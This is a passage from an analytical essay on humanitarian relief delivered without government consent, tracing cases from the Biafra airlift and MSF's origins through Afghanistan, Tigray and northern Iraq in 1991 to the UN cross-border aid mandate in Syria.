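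The ICRC sought permission, and Gowon authorized its flights in early 1968, but they amounted to one plane a night (Goetz, *Humanitarian issues in the Biafra conflict*, 2001). In August the ICRC suspended them after ground fire forced one plane back and another was shot at (The Press, *Aid Flights Halted*, 1968). On 3 September the government agreed to an emergency airlift for ten days only (NZPA-Reuter, *Emergency Lift To Biafrans Agreed On*). The airlift ran until the following June, so for most of that time it seems to have depended more on the government's tolerance than on clear consent.

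Pilots landed in the dark because Nigerian jets could attack by day. Uli had room for about eight planes, and those carrying arms had priority, according to Time's *Biafra*. When a Nigerian bomber appeared, the Biafran ground crews ran for cover and left pilots and church officials to unload the food. George Washington University's *Joint Church Aid (JCA) Forms* reports that 25 of the consortium's pilots were killed.

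In June 1969 the Nigerian air force shot down a Swedish Red Cross plane. The government said it had repeatedly asked the ICRC to fly by day, when nobody could mistake its aircraft, according to George Washington University's *Red Cross Ceases Air Deliveries to Aid Biafra*. On 30 June the government also removed the ICRC as coordinator of relief in Nigeria. The ICRC stopped its airlift. The churches cut back their flights for a time and then carried on without permission.

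### Which side refused what

Each side accepted relief in principle but rejected arrangements that would have helped its enemy. Biafra's leader, Colonel Odumegwu Ojukwu, refused daylight flights for fear that Nigerian jets would follow the relief planes in and destroy the airstrip. According to Kissinger's survey, Biafra's arms planes were also safer flying at night among relief planes. Nigeria's government wanted the relief planes to fly by day so that the arms planes would lose that protection.

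The government also wanted relief planes to take off from its own territory, or at least to land there for inspection. Biafra objected that this would leave its food supply in the hands of an enemy that might poison it. Relief agencies expected endless arguments over whether fuel and spare parts counted as relief.

On 1 August 1969 the ICRC proposed a compromise, whose text is in the US State Department's *Telegram 2740 From the Mission to the European Office*. Its planes would use a fixed air corridor at fixed hours. Inspectors would check cargo and crew at the ICRC's bases in Dahomey (now Benin) and Equatorial Guinea, and either side could put observers on board. Biafra's leaders appear to have agreed on 15 August, judging by the ICRC's notice *Nigeria* (1969). Nigeria's government did not agree, because all the inspections would be outside Nigeria. The American embassy thought the ICRC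 had failed to consider sovereignty, according to the US State Department's *Nigerian Civil War*, a collection of document summaries.

The ICRC then offered to let the government order planes to land at random for inspection on Nigerian soil. Gowon accepted daylight flights for three weeks, reportedly against the wishes of almost his whole cabinet, and his government signed an agreement in September. Biafra rejected it because it lacked an adequate guarantee that Nigeria would not exploit the flights militarily. In October, Biafra also turned down an American proposal to keep arms planes out of Uli during daylight. According to the US State Department, one White House official thought the ICRC had handled the talks badly by committing Nigeria before securing Biafra's agreement.

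A land corridor could have carried far more aid than aircraft could. The Nigerian government supported one in theory but objected to specific proposals. Biafra feared a surprise attack along the road and wanted a force as large as the Nigerian army to police it. In June 1969 the American relief coordinator announced that both sides had agreed to a route up the Cross River, according to the US State Department's *Telegram 99708 From the Department of State to the Embassy in Nigeria* (1969). Biafra later attached conditions that, in the American view, cancelled its acceptance. By November the river was also too low for the route to replace the airlift, and no corridor opened before the war ended.

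Kissinger's survey concluded that "the balance of guilt rests with Biafra", whose leaders saw political advantage in hunger. That verdict is fair for the daylight flights, especially after September 1969, but overall it is too generous to the Nigerian government, whose blockade made the airlift necessary. According to the same survey, the government would hardly have minded winning by starvation. The Protocols did not ban starvation until 1977.

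### Whether the airlift prolonged the war

Critics of the airlift say that Biafra had lost the war by May 1968, when Nigerian troops took Port Harcourt and cut Biafra off from the sea. It held out for another twenty months. Pérouse de Montclos attributes much of this to relief, which he argues gave the secessionists money, transport and a cause that foreigners would support.

Biafra raised money for the war by selling local currency to relief agencies. In January 1968 Nigeria issued new banknotes, which made the old ones in Biafra worthless, and Biafra's own pound had no value abroad. Relief agencies and missions needed local money to work in the enclave and buy yams and cassava flour there, so they bought it with hard currency. A 1969 estimate put their payments at £4.3 million, more than twice the £2 million that came from the French secret service. Another estimate is that Biafra spent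 15 percent of $250 million in humanitarian aid, or $37.5 million, directly on military items. At the exchange rate of the time, £4.3 million was only about $10 million. The estimates cover different things and possibly different periods, but the gap is a reason to distrust any precise figure. By either estimate, relief was a major source of war finance.

Relief flights into Biafra gave cover to arms flights, since Nigerian gunners could not easily tell the two apart in the dark and shooting down a food plane brought bad publicity. Joint Church Aid helped enlarge the airstrip at Uli, which the ICRC refused to do. American diplomats reported that Biafra's small air force got fuel from relief planes. Carl Gustaf von Rosen, a Swedish count who ran the church airlift in August and September 1968, rebuilt that air force in 1969.

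The effect of publicity is harder to measure. Photographs of starving children made Biafra's cause famous, and the French secret service spread the claim that Nigeria was committing genocide. But the photographs showed real starvation, whether or not they helped Ojukwu, and would probably have circulated without an airlift.

Biafra would have fought on for some time without relief. Dan Jacobs, who wrote a history of the crisis, pointed out that arms planes kept landing at Uli when the relief flights stopped. An American report of July 1969 found that Biafra had enough calories to last the summer without relief shipments, though protein was running out. Soldiers can fight for a long time on yams, but small children on the same diet develop kwashiorkor, a swelling disease caused by lack of protein. The relief food may therefore have mattered much less to the army than the agencies' money and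 the busy airstrip did.

The British government argued that the quickest way to save lives was to let Nigeria win. Charities replied that Biafra's defeat might lead to a massacre, because mobs and soldiers had killed thousands of Igbos in northern Nigeria in 1966. Kissinger's survey put the odds of some slaughter after a Nigerian victory at even or higher. By August 1969 the CIA had concluded that Gowon did not intend genocide and would try to prevent killings. No genocide followed Biafra's surrender in January 1970, so Britain's argument looks better in hindsight than it did to those deciding in 1968. Pérouse de Montclos, a harsh critic of the airlift, admits that nobody knows whether interrupting it for longer would have saved lives.

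### How many lives it saved

Defenders of the airlift often say that it saved more than a million lives, usually without showing how they calculated the number. *The international humanitarian response to famine in Tigray, Ethiopia* (Phillips, Roy and Gebregziabher, 2022) says only that the relief effort "undoubtedly saved many lives". Phillips worked for the ICRC and UNICEF during the war, so he knew the operation first-hand but was not a detached judge of it.

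Researchers disagree on how many people died. Tufts University reports estimates that start at 500,000 or lower, while Heerten and Moses give a range of one to three million. According to *Hypertension, Diabetes and Overweight*, a medical study of famine survivors, military violence caused about a tenth of the deaths and hunger caused most of the rest. Because the death toll is uncertain by a factor of three or more, any estimate of the deaths that relief prevented will be at least as uncertain.

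Judged by tonnage, the airlift was too small to feed Biafra. In early 1969 relief agencies put the need at 30,000 to 40,000 tons a month, and the airlift never reached its capacity of 4,000. But a small amount of the right food can save many children. Before flights from Equatorial Guinea stopped in January 1969, planes were bringing in about 300 tons of protein concentrate a week. A Red Cross doctor had found at least 300,000 children with kwashiorkor in early 1968. That would be nearly a kilogram a week for each child, enough to make a real difference, but much of the concentrate did not reach them, and the number of sick children had grown by then. The airlift could well have saved hundreds of thousands of lives, but the evidence does not support a firm number.

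### The founding of Médecins Sans Frontières

Bernard Kouchner, one of the French doctors who worked in Biafra, defied the rules of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) by campaigning against Nigeria when he got home. In a popular account, the doctors witnessed a genocide, the ICRC ordered them to keep quiet, and they broke away to found Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF).

The ICRC was less strict about silence than this suggests. In *Organising the unpredictable*, Desgrandchamps (2012) found from the ICRC's archives that it tolerated and even welcomed volunteers' public statements about its work, and reprinted some of their articles. It was much more reluctant to let staff denounce the Nigerian government. When some staff wanted the ICRC to condemn the bombing of civilians, it drew up guidelines on when to speak out. The aid journal *Alternatives Humanitaires* likewise describes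 the doctors' revolt as "greatly overstated".

MSF also had a second group of founders. After a cyclone devastated East Pakistan in 1970, the French medical journal *Tonus* appealed for volunteers to treat disaster victims. Eleven doctors and two journalists founded MSF in Paris in December 1971, and its first missions followed an earthquake in Nicaragua and a hurricane in Honduras, according to the BBC World Service's *The birth of Médecins Sans Frontières*. Its original charter barred members from interfering in states' internal affairs or commenting publicly on events they witnessed. That rule makes it unlikely that MSF was founded mainly to protest against silence. MSF took up public testimony later and then traced the practice back to Biafra.

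The genocide that the doctors denounced was at best unproven. Brauman, a former president of MSF, calls it fabricated in the subtitle of his conference paper *Biafra* (2004).

### Afghanistan in the 1980s

After the Soviet invasion of December 1979, Afghanistan's government kept most Western agencies out of the resistance-held countryside. MSF and two other French medical charities, Aide Médicale Internationale and Médecins du Monde, sent small teams in from Pakistan without visas. The teams walked over the mountains with resistance caravans, sometimes for weeks, carrying their medicines on horses and mules. They ran clinics in valleys under the protection of local commanders.

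The doctors depended on the commander, who could decide where they worked. He also benefited, because a clinic treated his wounded and gave villagers a reason to stay in an area that supported his men. Pérouse de Montclos counts Peshawar, the Pakistani city where much of this aid began its journey, among the relief hubs that supplied fighters.

When bombing destroyed crops, some agencies took in cash so that villagers could buy food from traders. Cash was lighter than grain and did not need a convoy, but it was easier to steal. Agencies asked for receipts, thumbprints and photographs and sent Afghan monitors to the villages. A commander could stage most of this evidence, and a monitor who reported him might need his permission to travel for his next visit.

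Soviet and Afghan government aircraft bombed several of the French clinics. In 1983 soldiers captured Philippe Augoyard, a doctor with Aide Médicale Internationale, and a court in Kabul sentenced him to eight years in prison, but the government released him within months. Aid workers were also in danger in areas held by the resistance. In 1990 gunmen murdered an MSF worker in one such area in the north-east, and MSF withdrew from the country.

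### Eritrea and Tigray in the 1980s

In northern Ethiopia, foreign agencies left most of the crossing to local people. Two rebel movements held much of the countryside in Eritrea and Tigray, and each had a relief organisation, the Eritrean Relief Association and the Relief Society of Tigray. From 1981 a group of church agencies supplied both through an office in Sudan called the Emergency Relief Desk. Trucks crossed from Sudan at night and hid from Ethiopian aircraft during the day. Some donors also had programmes in government territory and feared expulsion, so a shared office that attracted little attention suited them.

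This system could move much more food than mules could, and it relied on organisations that knew which villages were hungry but belonged to one side of the war. Donors could check that trucks had left Sudan and visit some distributions, but they mostly had to trust the rebels' records.

The agencies' use of cash caused the longest argument. Western Tigray often had surplus grain, so agencies bought it there and had it distributed in hungrier districts, which was cheaper than trucking food from the coast. In 2010 the BBC broadcast claims by former rebels that some of the grain merchants had been rebels in disguise and that most of the money had gone on weapons and politics. Aid workers who had carried the cash disputed this, and the BBC apologised for implying that money from the charity Band Aid had bought arms. The apology did not establish what had happened to every other agency's money,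 and twenty-five years after the purchases, neither side could prove its case from the receipts.

Agencies working with the government's permission could also lose it. In April 1988 Ethiopia ordered foreign relief workers out of Eritrea and Tigray, which ended much of the permitted work there but not the deliveries from Sudan. Permitted aid could benefit the military too. Pérouse de Montclos notes that the army used roads that Save the Children had built in Ethiopia.

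### Why the Red Cross waited for consent

The ICRC needed the cooperation of governments more than the church agencies did, because it visited prisoners and worked on both sides of a front. In early 1969, about four million people in the Nigerian war depended on outside relief and medicine, and at least half of them relied on the Red Cross operation in government territory. If the ICRC had defied the government over Biafra, it could have lost access to those people. Joint Church Aid worked only on the Biafran side, so it did not face that risk.

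This concern affected even the choice of airports. When Equatorial Guinea obstructed the flights in late 1968, the head of the ICRC operation, Auguste Lindt, wanted to move them to Gabon. Gabon had recognised Biafra and was the main base for its arms flights, so ICRC headquarters overruled him and moved part of the airlift to Dahomey. The Nigerian government still expelled Lindt in 1969, partly because it found him arrogant, and took over relief in its own territory.

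Some ICRC officials then wanted to become "revolutionary humanitarians", in the words of an American diplomatic report, but the organisation did not resume its flights without consent. Instead, it passed its money, food and aircraft to the French and Scandinavian Red Cross societies in São Tomé and Gabon, which were flying to Biafra anyway. The ICRC kept its own record of respecting consent while its supplies went in without it. This saved the food from going to waste and left the ICRC free to negotiate in other wars, though critics may call it hypocritical.

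MSF sent doctors over the mountains into Afghanistan. The ICRC instead opened a hospital in Peshawar in 1981 for wounded people who could reach Pakistan, and kept asking the Afghan government for access. Until 1987 the government allowed ICRC delegates only short stays. This approach did not help people who were too badly hurt to travel, while MSF's doctors could treat at least a few of them. But once the ICRC had permission, it could open a surgical hospital in Kabul and visit prisoners, which no clandestine team could have done.

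### *Droit d'ingérence*

Kouchner wanted the law to recognise what the French doctors were already doing. He had left MSF to found Médecins du Monde in 1980, and in 1987 he and Mario Bettati, a law professor, held a conference in Paris on humanitarian law and morality. They published its proceedings as *Le Devoir d'ingérence*, "the duty to interfere". The moral claim was that a doctor's duty to a patient does not stop at a border. Bettati developed a legal version, *droit d'ingérence*, in which victims have a right to help, so those who bring it need free access to them. The host government would have the first chance to provide relief, and outsiders could step in if it failed. Bettati compared their access to innocent passage, the right of ships to cross another state's coastal waters if they do no harm.

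The analogy between a relief team and a ship in innocent passage has a weakness. The ship only sails through, but the relief team has to stop and decide who gets food, and in a civil war those decisions can affect who controls a town.

Kouchner joined the French government in 1988, and France took the idea to the UN General Assembly. Resolution 43/131, adopted that December, recognised the work of NGOs and invited states in need of help to give them access to victims. Resolution 45/100 of December 1990 added the possibility of temporary relief corridors. Neither text contains a right to interfere, although French supporters presented the two as the beginning of one. Resolution 43/131 reaffirms the sovereignty of affected states and gives them the primary role in starting and organising relief. The corridors in resolution 45/100 depend on concerted action with the affected governments. Both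 texts are also only recommendations, as is the Assembly's 1991 resolution on humanitarian assistance.

Brauman, then president of MSF, opposed the doctrine of a right to interfere, although MSF was still sending teams into Afghanistan without visas. He objected that it blurred the difference between a private doctor who crosses a border and a state that does so. A doctor has no army and can be neutral, but a state has interests, and the doctrine would let it present a military operation as relief. Governments could also use aid to avoid harder political decisions about a war.

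Many formerly colonized states feared that powerful countries would use a right to intervene against weak ones and never the reverse. Their fear had a historical basis. Pérouse de Montclos points out that France sent troops to Lebanon in 1860 to protect Christians, and that European powers colonized Africa in the name of ending the slave trade. During the Biafran war, Gowon told foreign observers that relief organisations should drop their "racist overtones" and quietly support local efforts. In 2000 the Group of 77, which represents more than 130 developing countries, rejected "the so-called 'right' of humanitarian intervention" as having no basis in the UN Charter.

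It does not answer Brauman's objection to say that some of these governments had their own reasons to defend sovereignty, since they did not want foreigners to feed the rebels they were fighting. The rules on sovereignty do not bind NGOs directly, so a *droit d'ingérence* would have given the French doctors in Afghanistan little that they lacked. It would not have protected them from bombs or from a court in Kabul. It would have mattered much more to a foreign government that wanted to send soldiers.

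## Relief under military protection in northern Iraq, 1991

In April 1991 foreign governments sent soldiers into northern Iraq to bring relief to Kurds who had fled Iraq's army. The United States led the operation, called Provide Comfort, and twelve other countries contributed forces. Iraq's government had not invited them, and the Security Council had not authorized force. Within about two months nearly all the refugees on the Turkish border had left the mountains, but foreign aircraft patrolled the region for another twelve years.

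### The flight to the mountains

After an American-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in the Gulf War, Kurds in northern Iraq rose against Saddam Hussein's government in early March 1991. Iraqi troops crushed the revolt within about a month. Kurdish civilians had good reason to expect a massacre, because the government had gassed them many times. Its gas attack on the town of Halabja three years earlier killed up to 5,000 people, according to Human Rights Watch's *Whatever Happened to the Iraqi Kurds?* (1991).

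The US public health agency, CDC (1991), estimated that about 400,000 people fled to the mountains on the Turkish border and another 1.3 million to Iran. Turkey faced unrest among its own Kurds and refused to admit the refugees in large numbers, according to Haulman's *Crisis in Iraq*, a history of the US Air Force's part in the operation. The refugees on the Turkish border camped on cold slopes without enough food, shelter or clean water.

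Turkish Kurds brought the refugees 2,000 tons of supplies in 200 trucks before the armies arrived. A provincial governor told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that any aid that had reached refugees on the eastern half of the border by about 11 April came from these local efforts. Officials there had handed out 20,000 of the 300,000 blankets needed, and each loaf of bread had to feed four people for a day.

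### What the Security Council decided

Turkey, France and Iran wrote to the UN about the crisis in the first days of April. The Security Council responded on 5 April by adopting resolution 688 (1991). Ten members voted for it, Cuba, Yemen and Zimbabwe voted against it, and China and India abstained. The Council condemned the repression of Iraqi civilians and demanded that it end. It also insisted that Iraq give international humanitarian organizations immediate access to everyone in need, in all parts of the country, and appealed to all member states to contribute to the relief effort.

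The resolution does not mention Chapter VII of the UN Charter, under which the Council can order enforcement, and it neither orders enforcement nor authorizes anyone to use force. The Council did find that the consequences of the repression, including the flow of refugees across borders, threatened peace in the region, a finding Chapter VII requires before enforcement. It also recalled the Charter's ban on UN intervention in domestic affairs and reaffirmed Iraq's sovereignty and territorial integrity. The word "decides" appears only once, where the Council keeps the matter on its agenda.

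It is therefore debatable whether Iraq had a legal duty to obey. An ICRC casebook leaves this as a question for discussion.

The American, British and French governments presented their operation as support for the resolution. Their case had some basis in the text. The Council had found a threat to peace, Iraq had rejected its demands, and the appeal to member states did not limit what they could contribute, so army trucks and aircraft could count. Britain later argued that customary law allows intervention in cases of extreme humanitarian need, even without the Council's authorization.

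The reply is that an appeal to help with relief does not permit a state to take control of another state's territory. The Council had insisted on access for humanitarian organizations, which do not include armies. It had explicitly authorized force against Iraq under Chapter VII in November 1990, to free Kuwait, and could have done so again if it had wanted to. Many governments distrusted Britain's argument from custom for the same reason they distrusted the French *droit d'ingérence*, which it resembled.

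The critics have the better case on the wording of the resolution, though American military histories tend to obscure this. Haulman writes that the Council "authorized" a relief effort on 3 April, two days before it voted. *1991*, a US Air Force fact sheet on the operation, also says the Council authorized relief.

### From airdrops to ground troops

American cargo planes began dropping supplies on 7 April and soon delivered about 600 pallets a day. Fighters and ground-attack aircraft escorted relief flights in case Iraqi forces attacked them, according to the Government of Canada's *Operation PROVIDE COMFORT (II)*. At first, planners chose some food and clothing that the Kurds would not eat or wear, and too little aid reached the people who needed it most. Some loads landed on refugees and killed or injured them, as airdrops into Gaza did decades later.

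By 23 April allied planes and helicopters had delivered 5,915 tonnes of supplies, of which the United States provided 4,056 and Britain 921, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1991), the record of the British parliament. That is about 15 kilograms for each of the 400,000 refugees, or nearly 900 grams a day since the drops began, though some of the weight was presumably tents and blankets. This was still many times more per person than the airlift the US Navy proposed for Myanmar in 2008 would have provided. Trucks then gradually replaced aircraft, according to the US Department of Defense (1996).

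An airlift alone could not get the refugees off the mountain, because Turkey would not take them in and they would not go home while Iraqi troops were there. The coalition therefore decided to clear Iraqi forces from part of the north, an area that became known as the safe havens. An American general, John Shalikashvili, took command of the enlarged operation on 17 April. Two days later, coalition officers told Iraqi officers that troops would enter the next day, and did not ask for permission, according to *Operation PROVIDE COMFORT* by Jones (1991), who commanded the main Marine unit involved.

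The troops went in prepared to fight. According to *Emergency Phase*, a US Army newsletter on the lessons of the operation, they needed to be able to force their way in and attack. But the US Department of Defense reported that Iraqi units "invariably fell back". The security zone eventually covered several thousand square miles and included the towns of Zakho, Amadiya and Dohuk. Within a month the task force had more than 20,000 members, over half of them American.

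### The agreement Iraq signed

On 18 April, two days before the troops went in, Iraq's foreign minister signed a memorandum with the UN in Baghdad. UN secretary-general Pérez de Cuéllar (1991) sent the text to the Security Council in *Lettre datée du 30 mai 1991, adressée au Président du Conseil*. The memorandum's opening records that Iraq had not accepted resolution 688. Iraq nevertheless agreed to let the UN set up humanitarian centres wherever they were needed, with priority for areas near the borders. The UN could fly in relief and bring it by road from neighbouring countries, provided that the government agreed to the arrangements. Iraqi soldiers were to let supplies through, and all civilians in need were entitled to help. Another clause protected Iraq's sovereignty and barred interference in its internal affairs.

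The UN had Iraq's written consent for relief in northern Iraq, including cross-border deliveries, but the coalition's armies had none, so it is misleading to cite the case simply as relief without consent. The memorandum did not invite foreign troops. On the day Iraq signed it, Iraq's UN ambassador wrote to the secretary-general about American and Saudi air activity over the country, according to the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Letter dated 18 April 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1991).

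Iraq's consent was hardly free, since it had lost a war weeks earlier and coalition aircraft were already over its territory. A treaty is void if one side obtains it by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter, so a lawyer could question whether the memorandum was valid. But Iraq also had its own reasons to sign, as UN centres that depended on its agreement were preferable to a foreign army. According to Hansard, Iraq agreed in November to extend the memorandum to June 1992. By November the coalition's ground forces had left both Iraq and southern Turkey, but its aircraft remained, so Iraq was still under pressure.

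An annex of 25 May let the UN deploy up to 500 guards in Iraq, with no more than 150 in any one region. Some could carry handguns supplied by Iraq. The first ten guards had reached Dohuk on 19 May. They could watch over warehouses and transit camps but could not have stopped an Iraqi division. The guards' arrival made it easier for coalition troops to leave in July, but the Kurds still relied on coalition aircraft for protection.

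### Deaths in the camps

Médecins Sans Frontières and US Army Special Forces recorded deaths in the main border camps, starting on 11 April in at least three of them. The CDC reports that between 4 and 18 April, 4.0 to 10.4 people in every 10,000 died each day in those three camps. The rate was highest in Çukurca, at more than 45 times the normal rate for Iraq. By the second week of May, fewer than 2 in every 10,000 were dying each day in the four largest reporting camps. These counts probably missed some deaths, because some camps had no fixed burial sites.

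In May, researchers took a census of 17,863 people in a transit camp near Zakho, where refugees stopped on their way home, and asked about deaths since 29 March. Respondents reported 169 deaths per 10,000 people over about two months. At that rate, at least 6,700 of the 400,000 refugees on the border would have died, compared with about 500 in normal times. Children under five accounted for 63 percent of the deaths but about 18 percent of the people in the border camps.

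The total of 6,700 depends on roughly 300 deaths reported in one camp. People who went straight home may have died at a different rate, and families in which everyone died had nobody left to report the deaths. But the rise and fall in deaths matched separate records from the border camps, which makes the census more believable. The census does not cover the much larger number of refugees in Iran.

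Estimates at the time ranged widely. The Los Angeles Times reported on 26 April that an aid worker with Médecins Sans Frontières put the death rate in one camp at 25 per 10,000 a day. This is more than twice the highest rate the CDC later published, but the CDC figure was a two-week average and the camp may have had worse days.

The death rate peaked between 13 and 26 April, at an average of 5.7 per 10,000 people a day, and then fell to 2.2 over the following two weeks. Refugees began to return only in early May, so much of the fall came while most were still in the mountains, and the safe havens cannot explain that part.

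Better conditions in the camps can probably explain the fall in deaths. About three-quarters of the deaths involved diarrhoea, dehydration or malnutrition, and in early April as many as 70 percent of refugees had diarrhoea on the day of a survey. Acute malnutrition was not yet a major problem. Clean water, latrines and rehydration salts therefore mattered at least as much as food, and aircraft could not install a water system. American soldiers who reached the camps in the second week of April organised the distribution of food and tents, and worked with aid agencies on water and sanitation. Some of the fall in deaths might have happened anyway, since the weakest children tend to die first.

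The safe havens allowed refugees to leave the border camps. About 10,000 remained there on 6 June, down from 400,000 two months earlier. Without the safe havens, many would have had to spend the summer in crowded camps where cholera was already present, or go home and face the army they had fled.

### The conditions that made it possible

Iraq's defeat made the deployment much less dangerous. The coalition had just destroyed much of the Iraqi army and could have resumed the war, so Iraqi commanders had strong reason to withdraw. Myanmar's generals, whose army was intact, faced no such pressure in 2008. The coalition also had forces and bases nearby, including the large air base at Incirlik in southern Turkey.

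The operation needed Turkey's consent, though not Iraq's. Turkey wanted the refugees to go home, but it feared that a Kurdish state in Iraq would encourage its own Kurds to demand one. It renewed permission for at most six months at a time and allowed no more than 48 coalition combat aircraft. Sudan's government now renews permission at Adré in a similar way, for shorter periods. Turkish officers also shared command of the operation. According to Haulman, the coalition persuaded Iraq's Kurds not to cooperate with Kurdish separatists in Turkey. An independent relief agency would have found it hard to accept that task, because it served one state's security.

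Whether people got help also depended on where they were. The Council had insisted on access to all parts of Iraq, but the coalition secured only a zone near the Turkish border. The Institute of Current World Affairs (1991) reported that a traveller who visited displaced people farther east in June found they had received none of the aid. Cruger (1991) reported in the US military newspaper *Stars and Stripes* that in October hundreds of thousands of Kurds still lacked winter shelter, many of them near the Iranian border, and that fear of Iraqi attacks was delaying efforts to help them. If relief had been given by need alone, these people would have received more attention.

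### Twelve years of air patrols

President George H. W. Bush had called the operation an "interim measure", according to Friedman's *Operation Provide Comfort*. When the ground troops left Iraq in July, American, British, French and Turkish aircraft stayed to protect the zone and enforce a ban on Iraqi flights north of the 36th parallel. In October, Iraq withdrew its forces and the Kurds set up an autonomous region (Hiltermann 1997).

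Relief soon became a small part of the military operation. Over the winter of 1991–92, aircraft delivered 119 tons of food and water and some 4,000 bundles of clothing. The food and water amounted to about a third of what they had delivered on an average day in April 1991. In January 1993 an American pilot shot down an Iraqi fighter in the northern zone, and that year American aircraft repeatedly attacked Iraqi air defences in the northern and southern no-fly zones. In April 1994 the pilots of two American fighters mistook two American helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board.

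The patrols could not stop Kurdish factions from fighting each other. In August 1996 one faction invited Iraq's army to help it take the city of Irbil, inside the no-fly zone, and the army captured the city with tanks. The United States fired 44 cruise missiles at air defences in southern Iraq and extended the no-fly zone there. It also evacuated almost 7,000 people, many of whom had fled from the winning faction. Provide Comfort ended that December, but a successor operation with the same basic mission continued the patrols until the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Haulman faults the planners in Washington for never defining the conditions under which the patrols could stop.

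Haulman also credits the operation with saving thousands of refugees and discouraging another genocide. The second claim is plausible after Halabja, and many Kurds would surely have thought it justified twelve years of patrols. But the protection worked by keeping Iraq's government out of part of its own country, which even the plea of necessity could hardly excuse. Governments that suspect foreign relief of leading to a loss of territory can cite northern Iraq as a case where this happened.

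## How the Security Council authorized aid into Syria, and why it stopped

In July 2014 the Security Council decided that aid could enter Syria without the government's consent, a step it had not taken for northern Iraq. No foreign soldiers accompanied the trucks. UN agencies used this authority for nine years, until Russia vetoed its renewal in July 2023.

### From urging access to deciding it

The Council began with a non-binding statement in October 2013, when the war had killed more than 100,000 people. It urged the Syrian authorities to approve more relief organisations, issue visas and permits, and let aid in from neighbouring countries "where appropriate" (United Nations, *Security Council, Appalled at Deteriorating Humanitarian Situation in Syria, Urges Eased Access*, 2013). The statement also tied cross-border aid to the UN's guiding principles, under which relief should have the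 affected country's consent. The Moscow Times (2013) reported that Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, had said his government would support cross-border access only if Syria agreed.

On 22 February 2014 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2139, which demanded that all parties, "in particular the Syrian authorities", promptly allow UN agencies and their partners to cross front lines and borders (full text in United Nations, *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2139 (2014) to Ease Aid Delivery*, 2014). ELAC treats this demand as binding, which means that Syria had to consent even if it had a reason to refuse that the law would normally accept. The demand also covered Syria's neighbours, so Turkey and Jordan could cite the resolution if accused of interference.

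Syria still refused to let aid cross its borders, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2014). The resolution had obliged the government to consent but had left the decision to it.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2165 (2014)* (2014), adopted unanimously on 14 July 2014, took the decision away from the Syrian government. Under it, UN agencies and their partners "are authorized" to use certain routes, "with notification to the Syrian authorities". Like the 1991 resolution on Iraq, it contains a finding of a threat to peace in the region but does not mention Chapter VII of the UN Charter. But seven of its twelve operative paragraphs contain decisions, while the 1991 resolution contained no substantive ones. It also reminded member states that the Charter obliges them to carry out the Council's decisions.

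A month earlier, Syria had warned the Council that bringing aid into opposition areas without its consent would amount to an attack, according to The Moscow Times (2014). Churkin said after the vote that Russia had nevertheless supported the resolution because it respected Syria's sovereignty and nothing in it would automatically lead to the use of force, according to the United Nations' *With Millions of Syrians in Need, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2165 (2014)* (2014). The resolution also provided for inspections, required that Syria be notified of each shipment and expired after 180 days.

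The expiry date proved the most important of these limits, because the authorization lapsed unless the Council renewed it, and Russia could veto any renewal. If the Council had authorized the aid indefinitely, Russia would have needed a new resolution to end the authorization, and the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed that.

### What the mandate covered

The Council named four crossings: Bab al-Hawa and Bab al-Salam from Turkey, Al-Ramtha from Jordan and Al Yarubiyah from Iraq. It also authorized crossings "already in use" without listing them. ELAC found that aid had been entering through several others that spring, including Fishkhabour from Iraq and Al Masnaa from Lebanon. Naming them would have drawn attention to neighbours that feared trouble with Syria. The vague wording later left some organisations unsure which crossings they could use.

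The authorization covered UN agencies and their "implementing partners", which came to include NGOs that worked with the UN in other countries. The ICRC was not a UN partner and operated in Syria only with the government's consent.

The Council had also formally removed the need for government consent to cross-line convoys from government territory into opposition areas. But no organisation ever sent one without the government's specific authorization, because soldiers would have stopped it at a checkpoint or perhaps fired on it. The mandate was therefore effective only on routes without government soldiers.

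The first convoy crossed at Bab al-Salam on 24 July 2014, ten days after the vote. Its nine trucks carried food, shelter materials, and water and sanitation supplies, according to The Express Tribune's *First UN aid convoy enters Syria from Turkey* (2014).

### One truck's journey

In May 2020, the secretary-general sent the Council a review that described how a shipment travelled (United Nations, 2020). For example, a load of food bound for Idlib, in the north-west, might go through Bab al-Hawa.

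At least two days before a convoy left, the UN told the Syrian government what the trucks would carry, how many there would be, which agency owned the goods, where and when they would cross, and which district they were going to. The UN only had to give notice and did not need a reply. On the day, the agency loaded and sealed a Turkish truck and sent it to a yard at Reyhanli, near the border. Workers there loaded about 1,000 Syrian trucks a month, according to the Logistics Cluster's *Cross-loading Across Borders*.

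Turkish officials scan an empty Syrian truck for anything hidden inside before it meets the truck carrying the food. As labourers move the food to the Syrian truck, inspectors from the UN Monitoring Mechanism compare the load with the notice, open items at random and fill in a form. They then accompany the truck to the border so that nobody can tamper with it. Once it has crossed, the head of the mechanism confirms to the Syrian government that the cargo was humanitarian.

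A Syrian driver takes the food to a local partner's warehouse. The partner and a contractor hired by the UN check it against the delivery note. Contractors also watch and take photographs, stamped with the time and place, as staff hand out the food. Many packages carry a phone number that recipients can call to complain.

The Monitoring Mechanism had 22 staff and cost $2.3 million a year, or about $365 a truck at the average traffic up to May 2020. By then, its inspectors had never needed to interrupt a loading because they doubted what was in a shipment. This is good evidence that the trucks were not carrying weapons, which is what governments that close crossings usually say they fear.

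The evidence about what happened to the aid inside Syria is weaker. The UN made almost 2,000 checks in 2019 and found no sign of systemic diversion, but it was assessing its own operation and relied on contractors. Virtually no UN staff crossed with the goods. Visits needed clearance from the highest levels, and the UN rarely allowed them, and then only for a few hours. Turkey barred NGOs' international staff from crossing and at one point let each NGO send at most five Syrian employees.

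Resolution 2165 did not limit the authorization to goods, but according to ELAC, UN agencies did not send staff across the border. This was partly because of the danger and partly because the Syrian government could punish their offices in Damascus by refusing visas or blocking convoys, ELAC says. It calls the UN "timorous at every juncture" and says that running the operation from a distance contributed to allegations that aid was not reaching the intended recipients.

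### How much aid crossed

According to OCHA's factsheet *Syrian Arab Republic*, 58,955 UN trucks entered Syria under the Council's mandate. WFP sent about three-quarters of all the trucks that crossed between 2014 and 2025.

OCHA says the operation helped an average of 1.25 million people a year over more than a decade, but the number varied widely. In the north-west alone, cross-border food aid reached 560,000 people in January 2019 and 1.8 million in March 2020, after a government offensive drove almost a million people from their homes. By 2023, trucks were bringing supplies for about 2.7 million people each month, according to UN News' *Security Council fails to reach consensus on Syria aid lifeline* (2023).

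### Nine years of renewals

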